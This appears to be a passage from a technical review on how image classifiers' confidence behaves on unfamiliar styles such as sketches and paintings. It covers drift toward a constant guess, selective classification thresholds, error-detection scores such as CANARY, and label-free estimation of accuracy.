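Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish its images from the training images. They also measured the distance between the network's probabilities for each image and the constant guess, and averaged these distances. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the outputs tended to be to the constant guess. Because they measured each image separately, confident answers scattered across many classes would not be mistaken for a drift toward the constant guess.

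Kang and colleagues plot this trend but do not summarize its strength in a single number, and they say they cannot yet predict when it will occur or how far it will go. The calibration results on ImageNet-Sketch suggest it can stop early. DenseNet-161's mean confidence on the sketches probably stayed above 80%, while a constant guess among 1,000 equally common classes would have a confidence of 0.1%.

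Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals, the numbers computed from an image, pass through the layers. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only some directions, and the signals from training images lie mostly along those directions. When an image is unfamiliar, more of its signal lies outside those directions, so each layer passes less of it on. The signal keeps weakening over the later layers, until the constants built into the network largely determine the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant guess.

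They first observed this shrinking with rotated digits and noisy photographs, then in the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They also proved a related result for a simplified two-class network. When such a network is deep and wide, training tends to produce weights with roughly one strong direction per layer, and signals outside that direction nearly vanish by the last layer.

*Larger Norm More Transferable* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on moving classifiers between styles, also reported that images from a new domain had much shorter feature vectors than training images, and that slight changes of angle could then change the answer. A disturbance of length 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 2 by up to 30 degrees. Shortening can thus make errors more likely while also lowering their confidence.

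Xu and colleagues trained networks to produce longer vectors, using labelled images in one style and unlabelled images in another. Average accuracy on Office-Home rose from 46.1% to 67.3%. But longer vectors also tend to raise confidence, so the method may improve accuracy without improving calibration.

### What the drift means for referring answers

Kang and colleagues tested whether the drift could make a network more cautious. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for passing the image on. With these rewards, answering is better than passing on average only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

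One network learned to predict the reward for each choice: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer earns an average of −3.5 (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4). The network's constant guess therefore gives passing the highest reward, and the network passed on more images as they became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never passed, because no training image had "pass" as its correct label.

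The ordinary classifier in this comparison had no confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier with a threshold, after correcting its confidence with labelled images from the new test set. This classifier declined to answer more often as images became less familiar, and it set the upper limit for the comparison. So a drop in confidence helps an operator only if the system has a threshold or some other rule for acting on it.

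### Images that keep the vector long

The drift towards a constant guess has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to cause errors, the feature vectors became longer and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved similarly when the researchers added scattered noisy pixels. It predicted higher ages, perhaps because it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. By the same reasoning, hatching or brushwork that resembles a learned texture could keep the feature vector long and turn it towards the wrong class.

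Evidence on vector length from other unfamiliar images is mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a classifier with only two features so that its vectors could be plotted, and unfamiliar inputs had shorter vectors than familiar ones. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in a range of ready-made networks, photographs of classes outside ImageNet tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet's own photographs. Noise and single-colour images often had short ones.

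Müller and Hein argue that earlier reports of short vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues also found weaker signals in a ResNet-50 tested on art. The kind of image probably matters too. A sparse sketch on white paper somewhat resembles a single-colour image, while a detailed painting may activate many features strongly. Neither study directly compares sketches with paintings.

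Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) used *Deephys*, a tool for inspecting single features, to compare how features in the last layer of a ResNet-18 responded to ImageNet photographs and to ImageNet-Sketch. For three features picked at random, the strongest response to the sketches was 61%, 87% and 82% of the strongest response to the photographs. Because the responses weakened by different amounts, a change like this would turn the feature vector as well as shorten it.

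The same tool shows vectors that had turned towards a wrong class. The network classified a sketch of a soccer ball as a honeycomb, and the features that responded most to the sketch were those that respond to honeycombs in photographs. It classified a sketch of brain coral as wool, and the strongest features were those that respond to wool. Sarkar and colleagues chose these sketches to explain particular errors, so they do not show how often this happens.

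### A proof that confidence can approach 100%

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input to a network built from ReLU units, multiplying all the input's numbers by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This result seems to contradict the drift.

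The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. As the factor α grows, the input αx eventually enters one region and stays there. The score of class k is then

z(k) = α × s(k) + a(k)

where s(k) and a(k) no longer change. If class 1 has s = 0.3 and class 2 has s = 0.1, the gap between their scores grows by 0.2 for every increase of 1 in α. At a gap of 7, the confidence in a choice between these two classes is 99.9%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which holds for practically any trained network. Dividing all scores by a fixed temperature only delays the rise.

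The proof does not directly apply to pictures, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. So valid images can also produce extreme confidence, though few operators would receive images of noise like these.

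The two results are compatible because they involve different ways of moving away from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep the same pattern and multiply its values without limit, while Kang and colleagues change the picture but keep its values in the normal range. Multiplying the pixel values of a horse photograph does not turn it into a painting of a horse, so the proof does not predict how confident the network will be about the painting.

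Hein and colleagues' results on ordinary pictures, from the same study, are consistent with the drift. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 94.9% on photographs like those it was trained on, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 76.4% on photographs of other classes. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar pictures, but still far above the 10% that would result from spreading it evenly over the ten classes.

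*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that both results are correct in their own settings. It notes that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit and that normalization layers restrict the numbers inside a network. The limit on probabilities still allows confidence to approach 100% as the scores grow, and how much a normalization layer restricts the numbers depends on its type.

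### Style as the mean and spread of activations

*Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) introduced a method that transfers style by replacing the mean and standard deviation of a network's feature maps, so these statistics must reflect much of an image's style. Feuer and colleagues note that this method produced Stylized-ImageNet. But *CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2021) cautions that the mean and variance do not capture every aspect of style.

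Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each map:

new value = γ × (value − mean) / standard deviation + β

A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from its inputs, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by γ and adds β, both of which the network learns. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, the layer normally uses stored values from training, so a network trained on photographs rescales a sketch with a mean and standard deviation computed from photographs.

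Suppose a map has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on photographs, with γ = 1 and β = 0.

- On a sketch, the map's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. An important line produces a value of 4, well above the rest of the sketch. The layer turns this into (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5, and a ReLU unit then sets it to zero.
- On a painting with brushwork everywhere, the mean is 9. An average spot becomes (9 − 5) / 2 = 2, as strong as an unusually clear pattern in a photograph.

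Batch normalization's stored statistics can erase one feature and exaggerate another. If most features weaken together, the final feature vector gets shorter, and if they change by different amounts, its direction changes. Batch normalization with fixed statistics does not stop the growth in the proof by Hein and colleagues, because it only scales and shifts values by fixed amounts.

Instance normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of each map in the current image. The line in the sketch becomes (4 − 2) / 1 = 2, and the average spot in the painting becomes 0. This removes much of the style but can also remove useful information, such as the colour that helps to identify an orange. *Batch-Instance Normalization for Adaptively Style-Invariant Neural Networks* (2018) combines batch and instance normalization so that a network can keep some style information and remove the rest.

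Layer normalization computes its statistics across the features of a single image. This cancels any factor that multiplies all the features equally, but differences between features remain, so the feature vector can still change direction. Kang and colleagues compared small networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither, and found that signals shrank in a similar way on unfamiliar images, so normalization alone evidently does not prevent the drift.

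### Distance from the training images

If unfamiliarity causes errors, a classifier should be less accurate on images far from its training data. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tested this with six classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used a separate model, such as DINOv2, to compute a feature vector for every ImageNet training image and each test image. They accepted a classifier's answer only if enough training images lay within a set distance of the test image, where distance depended only on the angle between the vectors.

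The table shows results for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, with distances measured with DINOv2. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects and is much harder for these classifiers than ImageNet-V2. The last column, calculated from the reported gains, averages accuracy over coverage levels from 10% to 100%.

| Test photographs | Accuracy on all images | Average accuracy on accepted images |
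|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 70% | about 83% |
| ObjectNet | 27% | about 43% |

Answers were thus more often right for images near the training images. But even among the accepted ObjectNet images, more than half of the answers were wrong on average, and the gain varied widely between groups of classes. The gain also depended on the feature model. On ImageNet-V2, it was more than twice as large with DINOv2 as with the much smaller MobileNet-V2.

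Confidence also fell on the unfamiliar photographs. Kazanskii and Kasianov tested how well a detection method called ODIN could tell ImageNet pictures from those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. For ResNet-101, ODIN's best settings made it identical to ordinary confidence. Its AUROC was 0.89 for ObjectNet and 0.62 for ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.85 and 0.59 for distance in DINOv2's feature space. These figures measure how well each method separates collections of images, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

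The choice of feature model could matter even more for art, which neither test set contains. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million varied images and may place a sketch of a horse close to photographs of horses. The sketch would then pass the distance test even if a classifier trained only on photographs misclassified it with high confidence.

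## Can confidence separate right from wrong answers on a single artwork?

An operator with a single painting must decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or pass the painting to a person. Confidence helps somewhat, because right answers on art still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. But a confidence threshold chosen on photographs can let through many more errors on art, and an operator who wants reliable answers in an unfamiliar style may have to send most pictures to people.

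### Risk and coverage

In selective classification, the selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. Operators can usually lower it by reducing coverage, the share of answers they accept. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes the risk-coverage curve, the standard plot of this trade-off. At 100% coverage, the risk is the classifier's overall error rate.

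In the earlier example of 100 sketches, 20 of the 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and 40 of the 50 at confidence 0.5 were wrong. The table gives a few points on the curve, assuming the operator picks at random among answers with equal confidence.

| Coverage | Risk with confidence | Risk with perfect ranking | Risk with random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
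| 75% | 53% | 47% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. In the example, it is 0.462 when answers are ranked by confidence, 0.236 for a perfect ranking and 0.600 for a random one. Because AURC also depends on accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescale it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The normalized AURC here is (0.462 − 0.236) / (0.600 − 0.236), or 0.62.

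### Why a threshold from photographs fails

In the example of the 100 sketches, 40% of the answers the threshold accepted were wrong, compared with 10% on photographs, although ranking answers by confidence still helped. A threshold can fail in this way even if confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well on sketches and photographs, for example if the threshold accepts half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones in both styles.

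| | 100 photographs | 100 sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 8 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 5% | 44% |

The classifier makes four times as many errors on the sketches, so more errors pass the threshold, along with fewer right answers. If the new style also raises the confidence of wrong answers, as it probably did for the badly calibrated networks of Dong and colleagues, the error rate among answers that pass rises further.

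A statistical guarantee doesn't solve the problem. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certified confidence thresholds for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The method applies each candidate threshold to labelled calibration images, then uses the number of accepted answers and the number of errors among them to compute an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, if 100 accepted answers include no errors, the true error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. Testing many thresholds requires a stricter limit for each, because one might pass by luck.

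With 1,000 calibration images and a target of at most 5% errors, Gogulapati certified a threshold on entropy, a measure similar to confidence that uses all the class probabilities. It accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. But the guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images, and Gogulapati states that it does not cover arbitrary shifts. An operator therefore needs labelled paintings to certify a threshold for paintings.

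Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that as a shift gets stronger, the accuracy of the accepted answers drops further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but did not close this gap. The tests used artificial data points and tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital system, so they are only indirect evidence about art.

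### What error remains on art

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well on art as on photographs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested five networks and found AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 on ImageNet's photographs and 0.81 to 0.84 on ImageNet-R, with each network losing three to five points.

However, a good AUROC doesn't ensure a low error rate at a useful coverage. *ASPEST* (2023), a paper on choosing which pictures people should label, reports the coverage achieved using confidence on three DomainNet styles after training on the real photographs. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy, gives the coverage of a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer plus as many wrong ones as the target permits.

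| Style | Accuracy on all pictures | Target accuracy | Coverage with confidence | Coverage with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 33.4% | 80% | 21.5% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 26.3% | 70% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
| Sketches | 16.0% | 70% | 7.2% | 22.8% |

Out of 1,000 sketches, the operator could accept about 72 answers, of which about 21 would be wrong. People would have to review the other 928, including about 110 that the classifier had labelled correctly. Even this result assumes the best threshold for sketches, which the operator can find only with labelled sketches.

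A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, raised coverage to 9.9% on sketches and 22.4% on paintings. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy, which rose by about three points in both styles.

An operator can keep more of a classifier's answers when photographs are only moderately damaged. Cattelan and Silva tested a ResNet-50 that classified 80.8% of clean photographs correctly, but only 58.9% of photographs at the second of five levels of damage. An operator could get back to 80.8% accuracy on the damaged photographs by accepting only the most confident 52% of its answers.

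### When another score ranks better

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to describe the best possible ranking. It orders pictures by the ratio

how common such a picture is among right answers / how common it is among wrong answers

If the classifier's confidence on each picture equals its chance of classifying that picture correctly, ranking by confidence produces this order, and no other score can rank the pictures better. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition. In the earlier example of sketches and tattoos with the same confidence, a score that separates the two styles would improve the ranking even though confidence is calibrated overall.

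One simple alternative to confidence is the margin, the difference between the two highest class scores. Suppose a network gives drawing A a probability of 0.50 for its answer and 0.45 for the runner-up. For drawing B, it gives its answer a probability of 0.48 and each of the 52 other classes 0.01. A has slightly higher confidence, but B has a much larger margin (0.47 versus 0.05) because no other class comes close to its answer.

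Heng and Soh compared such scores on a CLIP model and on EVA, a network trained with ImageNet's labels. The table shows normalized AURC, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The table's distance scores compare a picture's feature vector with those of training images.

| Score | CLIP, ImageNet-R | CLIP, ImageNet-Sketch | EVA, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
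| Margin | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Distance to right minus distance to wrong training answers | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Margin combined with that difference | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Energy | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The margin clearly beats confidence in all three columns. But Heng and Soh mixed the art with ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a score does better just by ranking photographs above drawings. CLIP's confidence also ranked answers poorly on photographs alone, with a normalized AURC of 0.54 compared with 0.25 for the margin, so the art was not the main reason for its poor result.

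How much the margin helps can depend on how many answers the operator accepts. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tested a network called VOLO on a mix of ordinary and shifted images. For coverages up to 10%, the area under the curve was 0.46 for the margin and 1.33 for confidence. Over all coverages, the two were almost equal, at 9.72 and 9.59.

Cattelan and Silva help explain why the margin improves some networks more than others. They found no score better than confidence for 26 of 84 ImageNet classifiers, but other scores did considerably better for the remaining 58. In one of the worst cases, EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on confidence brought the error rate on photographs below 5%. With an adjusted score, an operator could accept 55% of its answers at an error rate of 2%.

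Networks with very high confidence tended to rank their answers well, while the rankings of networks with more moderate confidence were easier to improve. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and image mixing worsen the ranking, because they can leave too much probability on unlikely classes. A training method that makes a network less overconfident may therefore make its confidence less useful for choosing which answers to accept.

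### Adding a distance from the predicted class

Shin and Kim start from a limitation of any single number, which is that two pictures can have the same confidence even though their feature vectors differ considerably. ViT-B/16 describes a picture with 768 features and then reduces them to one confidence. From a given feature vector, confidence rises fastest in one direction. Small changes at right angles to that direction leave confidence practically the same, and there are 767 independent directions of this kind.

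This argument applies only to small changes, and the direction that matters differs from picture to picture. It also doesn't show that the other 767 directions contain anything useful about errors. To find out, Shin and Kim tried many ways of measuring distance in feature space and kept what still helped once they had combined it with confidence. Their method, CANARY, works in four steps:

1. It takes the training photographs that the network classified correctly and finds the 512 directions in which their feature vectors vary most. It removes these directions, because they mostly separate the classes, and confidence already reflects that. For ViT-B/16, 256 dimensions remain.
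2. For a new picture, it compares the remaining part of the feature vector with those of training photographs in the predicted class. The distance is the one to the 100th nearest photograph.
3. It converts confidence and distance into ranks between 0 and 1, using correctly classified validation photographs. A confidence rank of 0.5 means that the picture's confidence is higher than for half of those photographs. A distance rank of 0.01 means that 99% of them are closer to their class than the picture is.
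4. It combines the ranks as w × ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank). The weight w comes from ordinary photographs, so the method needs no labelled art.

The weight on confidence was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.80 for ConvNeXt-B, so distance has much less effect for ViT-B/16. Suppose a drawing has a confidence rank of 0.5 and a distance rank of 0.01. With ConvNeXt-B's weight, it scores the same as a drawing with a typical distance rank of 0.5 and a confidence rank of 0.19. With ViT-B/16's weight, the equivalent confidence rank is 0.41.

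Averaged over 77 shifted test sets, CANARY raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. But 75 of these sets consist of photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, so the results for ImageNet-R alone are more relevant to art. The table includes fDBD, a rival detector based on how far the feature vector is from the boundaries where the classifier's answer would change.

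| Network | Confidence, ImageNet photographs | Confidence, ImageNet-R | CANARY, ImageNet-R | fDBD, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.851 |

The worse a network's confidence ranked its answers on photographs, the more CANARY helped on ImageNet-R, so an operator could estimate the likely benefit before seeing any art. Architecture doesn't fully explain this pattern. Shin and Kim also compared two ViT-B/16 networks that differed only in their fine-tuning, and across the shifted test sets, CANARY gained 0.42 points on the one whose confidence ranked answers worse on photographs and 0.08 points on the other.

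Shin and Kim emphasise that CANARY ranked first on average, but fDBD did better on ImageNet-R for all five networks. Over the full 77 sets, fDBD was worse than plain confidence, with an AUROC of 0.815 for ViT-B/16. An operator who expects mainly art has reason to try fDBD. CANARY is safer for a mixture of art and damaged photographs, because it never lowered AUROC by more than 0.0002 in 385 combinations of network and test set.

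CANARY's gains on art are modest. For EfficientNet-B4, where it helped most, the chance that a wrong answer outranks a right one fell from about 19% to 16%. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't help when a picture looks typical of the wrong class. The sketch of a soccer ball that a ResNet-18 classified as a honeycomb may be such a case. If its feature vector is close to those of real honeycombs, the distance will be small and the error will keep its high rank.

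### Why most other detectors do worse than confidence

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 scores, including confidence. On average over the 77 sets, most of these scores ranked answers worse than confidence did. Many come from out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag unusual pictures, usually of unknown classes. A painting of a horse may be classified correctly even though it looks very different from the training photographs. A detector that flags it is working as designed, but an operator who takes the flag as a sign of error will distrust a correct answer.

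Heng and Soh reduce this problem by measuring an image's distance both to training images that the classifier got right and to those it got wrong. An unusual painting may be far from both groups, so the score uses only the difference between the two distances. For CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, this lowered the distance score's normalized AURC from 0.62 to 0.27 (lower is better). The method needs labelled training images. With about one per class, combining it with the margin still matched the margin alone on photographs.

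Many distance scores also repeat information in the confidence score, because the largest differences between feature vectors are usually differences between classes. In Shin and Kim's experiments, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

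Gogulapati's results show that adding a distance can even make a score worse at separating right from wrong answers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 and distance alone had 0.822. Combining confidence and entropy gave 0.924, but adding distance to the combination lowered it to 0.881. This distance used the whole feature vector, and the fitting procedure did not directly optimize the ranking. The experiment covered one network and one training run, so it is a reason for care when combining scores, but it does not show that distance is unhelpful in general.

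Some detectors fail because they depend on the absolute size of the class scores. The energy score, for example, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. If every class score rises by 10, energy also rises by 10, although the answer and all the probabilities stay the same. A busy painting that raises many scores could therefore make the classifier's answer look reliable. On ImageNet-R, energy had an AUROC of 0.65 for EfficientNet-B4, compared with 0.81 for confidence.

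How well a distance score works also depends on the network. On ImageNet-R, the distance to the nearest class centre had an AUROC of 0.81 for Swin-B but 0.35 for ViT-B/16, so with ViT-B/16 it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Such scores rely on a particular spread of feature vectors around each class centre, and Shin and Kim found that this spread differs considerably between networks. An operator who changes the classifier would have to retest the detector.

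### Restyling the picture and asking again

Another way to check a single answer is to change the picture's style and see whether the answer stays the same. Mehra, Zhang and colleagues propose this in *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization* (2023). Their program picks 10 or 15 training images at random and uses style transfer to make a copy of the test picture in the style of each. The classifier then labels every copy. The program accepts the most common label if its share of the copies reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the picture to a person.

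For example, if the classifier labels 9 of 15 copies of a sketch "horse", the agreement is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the sketch goes to a person. The method needs only the classifier's answers, so an operator can use it with a system that does not report its confidence. But it requires running style transfer and then classifying 10 or 15 pictures instead of one.

Mehra and colleagues tested the method on PACS with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows results when the model is trained in the ordinary way on one style and tested on the other three. Each figure is the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over all possible shares of pictures passed on.

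| Training style | Confidence | Restyling |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Cartoons | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Photographs | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| Sketches | 70.7% | 70.2% |

When the classifier was trained on photographs, the most relevant case here, restyling gained almost three points. In the same test, it lost one or two points with two other training methods meant to improve accuracy on new styles. Mehra and colleagues compared restyling with confidence 24 times on the original PACS pictures, covering three training methods and training on either one style or three. Restyling did better in 10 of those comparisons.

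Restyling did much better on PACS pictures that Mehra and colleagues had repainted in the styles of paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection, beating confidence in 20 of 24 comparisons. They attribute the advantage to the classifier's confident errors on unfamiliar styles. But they repainted these pictures with the same kind of style transfer that restyling uses, so restyling may be unusually good at undoing the change. The original pictures are better evidence about art made by people, and on those restyling had no consistent advantage over confidence.

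Checking whether the copies agree also can't catch every error. Style transfer keeps most outlines, so it is most likely to expose an answer that depends on brushwork. If a network mistakes a stethoscope for a hook because of its curve, the curve will probably survive in every copy. The network may then give the same wrong answer for all of them, and the program will accept it.

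## What can confidence over many unlabelled images tell an operator?

An operator who receives thousands of pictures a day can use confidence to estimate the accuracy of a whole batch or to notice that the pictures have changed. Errors in confidence on single images matter less for these purposes, because overconfidence on one image can offset underconfidence on another. On unfamiliar styles, though, these errors tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

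### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate is average confidence (AC). For n unlabelled images with confidences c(1), c(2), …, c(n),

AC(new) = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)] / n

If the classifier is overconfident, this estimate is too high. A second method, the difference of confidences, corrects for the overconfidence that the classifier already shows on labelled photographs:

estimated accuracy = accuracy(photographs) − [AC(photographs) − AC(new)]

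Suppose a classifier gets 76% of photographs right with a mean confidence of 80%, and its mean confidence on a new batch is 60%. Average confidence alone puts accuracy on the new batch at 60%. The difference method subtracts the 20-point fall in confidence from the original 76% accuracy, which gives 56%.

The subtraction assumes that the classifier is exactly as overconfident on the new images as on photographs, which is often false for art. From the confidence figures estimated earlier, the method predicts an accuracy of 35% to 49% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-Sketch, but the true accuracy is 20.2%.

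### Twelve networks on six sets of images

In 2021, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested both methods on 12 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to several kinds of ResNet (*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*). They used six test sets of images that had not been altered by algorithm, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For ImageNet-R, they compared renditions with photographs using only the classes it shares with ImageNet.

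They also tried a version of the difference method that does not assume a constant gap. Using photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, they fitted a straight line that predicts how much accuracy falls from how much confidence falls. If accuracy on the damaged photographs falls by 1.2 points for every point that confidence falls, the 20-point fall in confidence in the example predicts a 24-point fall in accuracy, and the estimated accuracy becomes 52%.

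| Method | Mean error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, plain subtraction | 7.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, with the fitted line | 5.0 points |

The average error of 5.0 points understates the error on art. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were the hardest of the six sets, and they remained so after the fitted line roughly halved the error on every set. Even the best method had larger errors on these two than plain average confidence had on the other four.

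A fitted line's accuracy depends on the images used to fit it. On the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, a line fitted on damaged photographs had an average error of 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on the six unaltered sets instead, the error fell to 29.3 points. The line fitted on damaged photographs also did not improve the estimates for one network whose training had included several kinds of artificial damage, perhaps because such a network responds unusually to those photographs.

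The same study tested several measures of how much the new images differ from photographs. None of them predicted accuracy on the six sets better than average confidence did. One, which trains a second classifier to tell the two collections apart, did little better than assuming that accuracy would not change. But on new kinds of artificial damage, nearly all of the measures beat average confidence, so an estimator that works well on blurred and noisy photographs may be of little use on paintings.

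### Counting answers above a threshold

The results from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, because later estimators are much more accurate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On labelled photographs, find the threshold at which the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. If the classifier gets 76% of photographs right, 76% of its confidences must be above the threshold.
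2. On new images, use the share of answers above the same threshold as the estimate. If 48% of the confidences are above it, the estimated accuracy is 48%.

Some answers above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. On the labelled photographs these two groups are equally large, so they cancel. On new images,

estimate − accuracy = share of wrong answers above the threshold − share of right answers below it

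Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 100 sketches right, with 20 wrong answers above the threshold and 5 right answers below it. Then 55 answers (35 right and 20 wrong) are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 55%, which is 15 points too high. The estimate can still be accurate despite some confident errors, but only if about as many right answers fall below the threshold.

Garg and colleagues also tried applying the threshold to entropy and compared both versions with a method based on disagreement between two networks. In that method, an operator trains the same network twice with different random choices and uses the share of images on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. This method doesn't use confidence, but it misses every error that both networks make in the same way.

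The table shows mean errors for a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling on photographs. The first column covers ImageNet-Sketch and three versions of ImageNet-V2. The second covers the same sets restricted to 200 classes, plus ImageNet-R.

| Estimator | 1,000 classes, four sets | 200 classes, five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Difference of confidences | 5.8 points | 7.8 points |
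| Disagreement between two networks | 6.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Threshold on confidence | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Threshold on entropy | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

Most of these sets contain photographs, so the errors on art could be larger than the averages, but only up to a limit. If the mean error over four sets is 0.8 points, the error on ImageNet-Sketch can't exceed four times that, or 3.2 points. By the same reasoning, the entropy method's error on ImageNet-R is at most about seven points, while the difference of confidences could be off by up to 23 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

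The method does worse when the pictures show unfamiliar varieties of the known classes. Garg and colleagues trained networks on broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, much as a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. Across four such tests, the entropy version's mean error ranged from 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 points for average confidence. A collection of medieval paintings could combine both problems, showing old kinds of ships and musical instruments in an unfamiliar style.

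### When confident answers crowd into a few classes

Mean confidence does not depend on which classes a network predicts. If a network labels every cartoon "comic book" with confidence 0.9, the mean is the same as if it had recognised a different object in each one with the same confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 label-free measures, some of which also reflect how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

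The most reliable measure overall was the nuclear norm. The program puts the class probabilities for all images into a table, with one row per image and one column per class. It then computes the table's singular values, which indicate how much the rows vary in different independent directions, adds them up and rescales the sum so that its maximum is 1. With 100 images and four classes, three extreme cases show how the measure works:

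| Predictions | Mean confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Each class 25 times, always with confidence 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same class 100 times, always with confidence 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every class at 0.25 for every image | 0.25 | 0.25 |

To estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, an operator has to fit a line on labelled test sets, much as Guillory and colleagues did. On 95 sets of damaged photographs, the nuclear norm explained 97% of the variation in a ConvNeXt's accuracy, while average confidence explained 54%. For several other networks, average confidence did nearly as well as the nuclear norm, so an operator who replaces a network can't assume that the same measure will still work.

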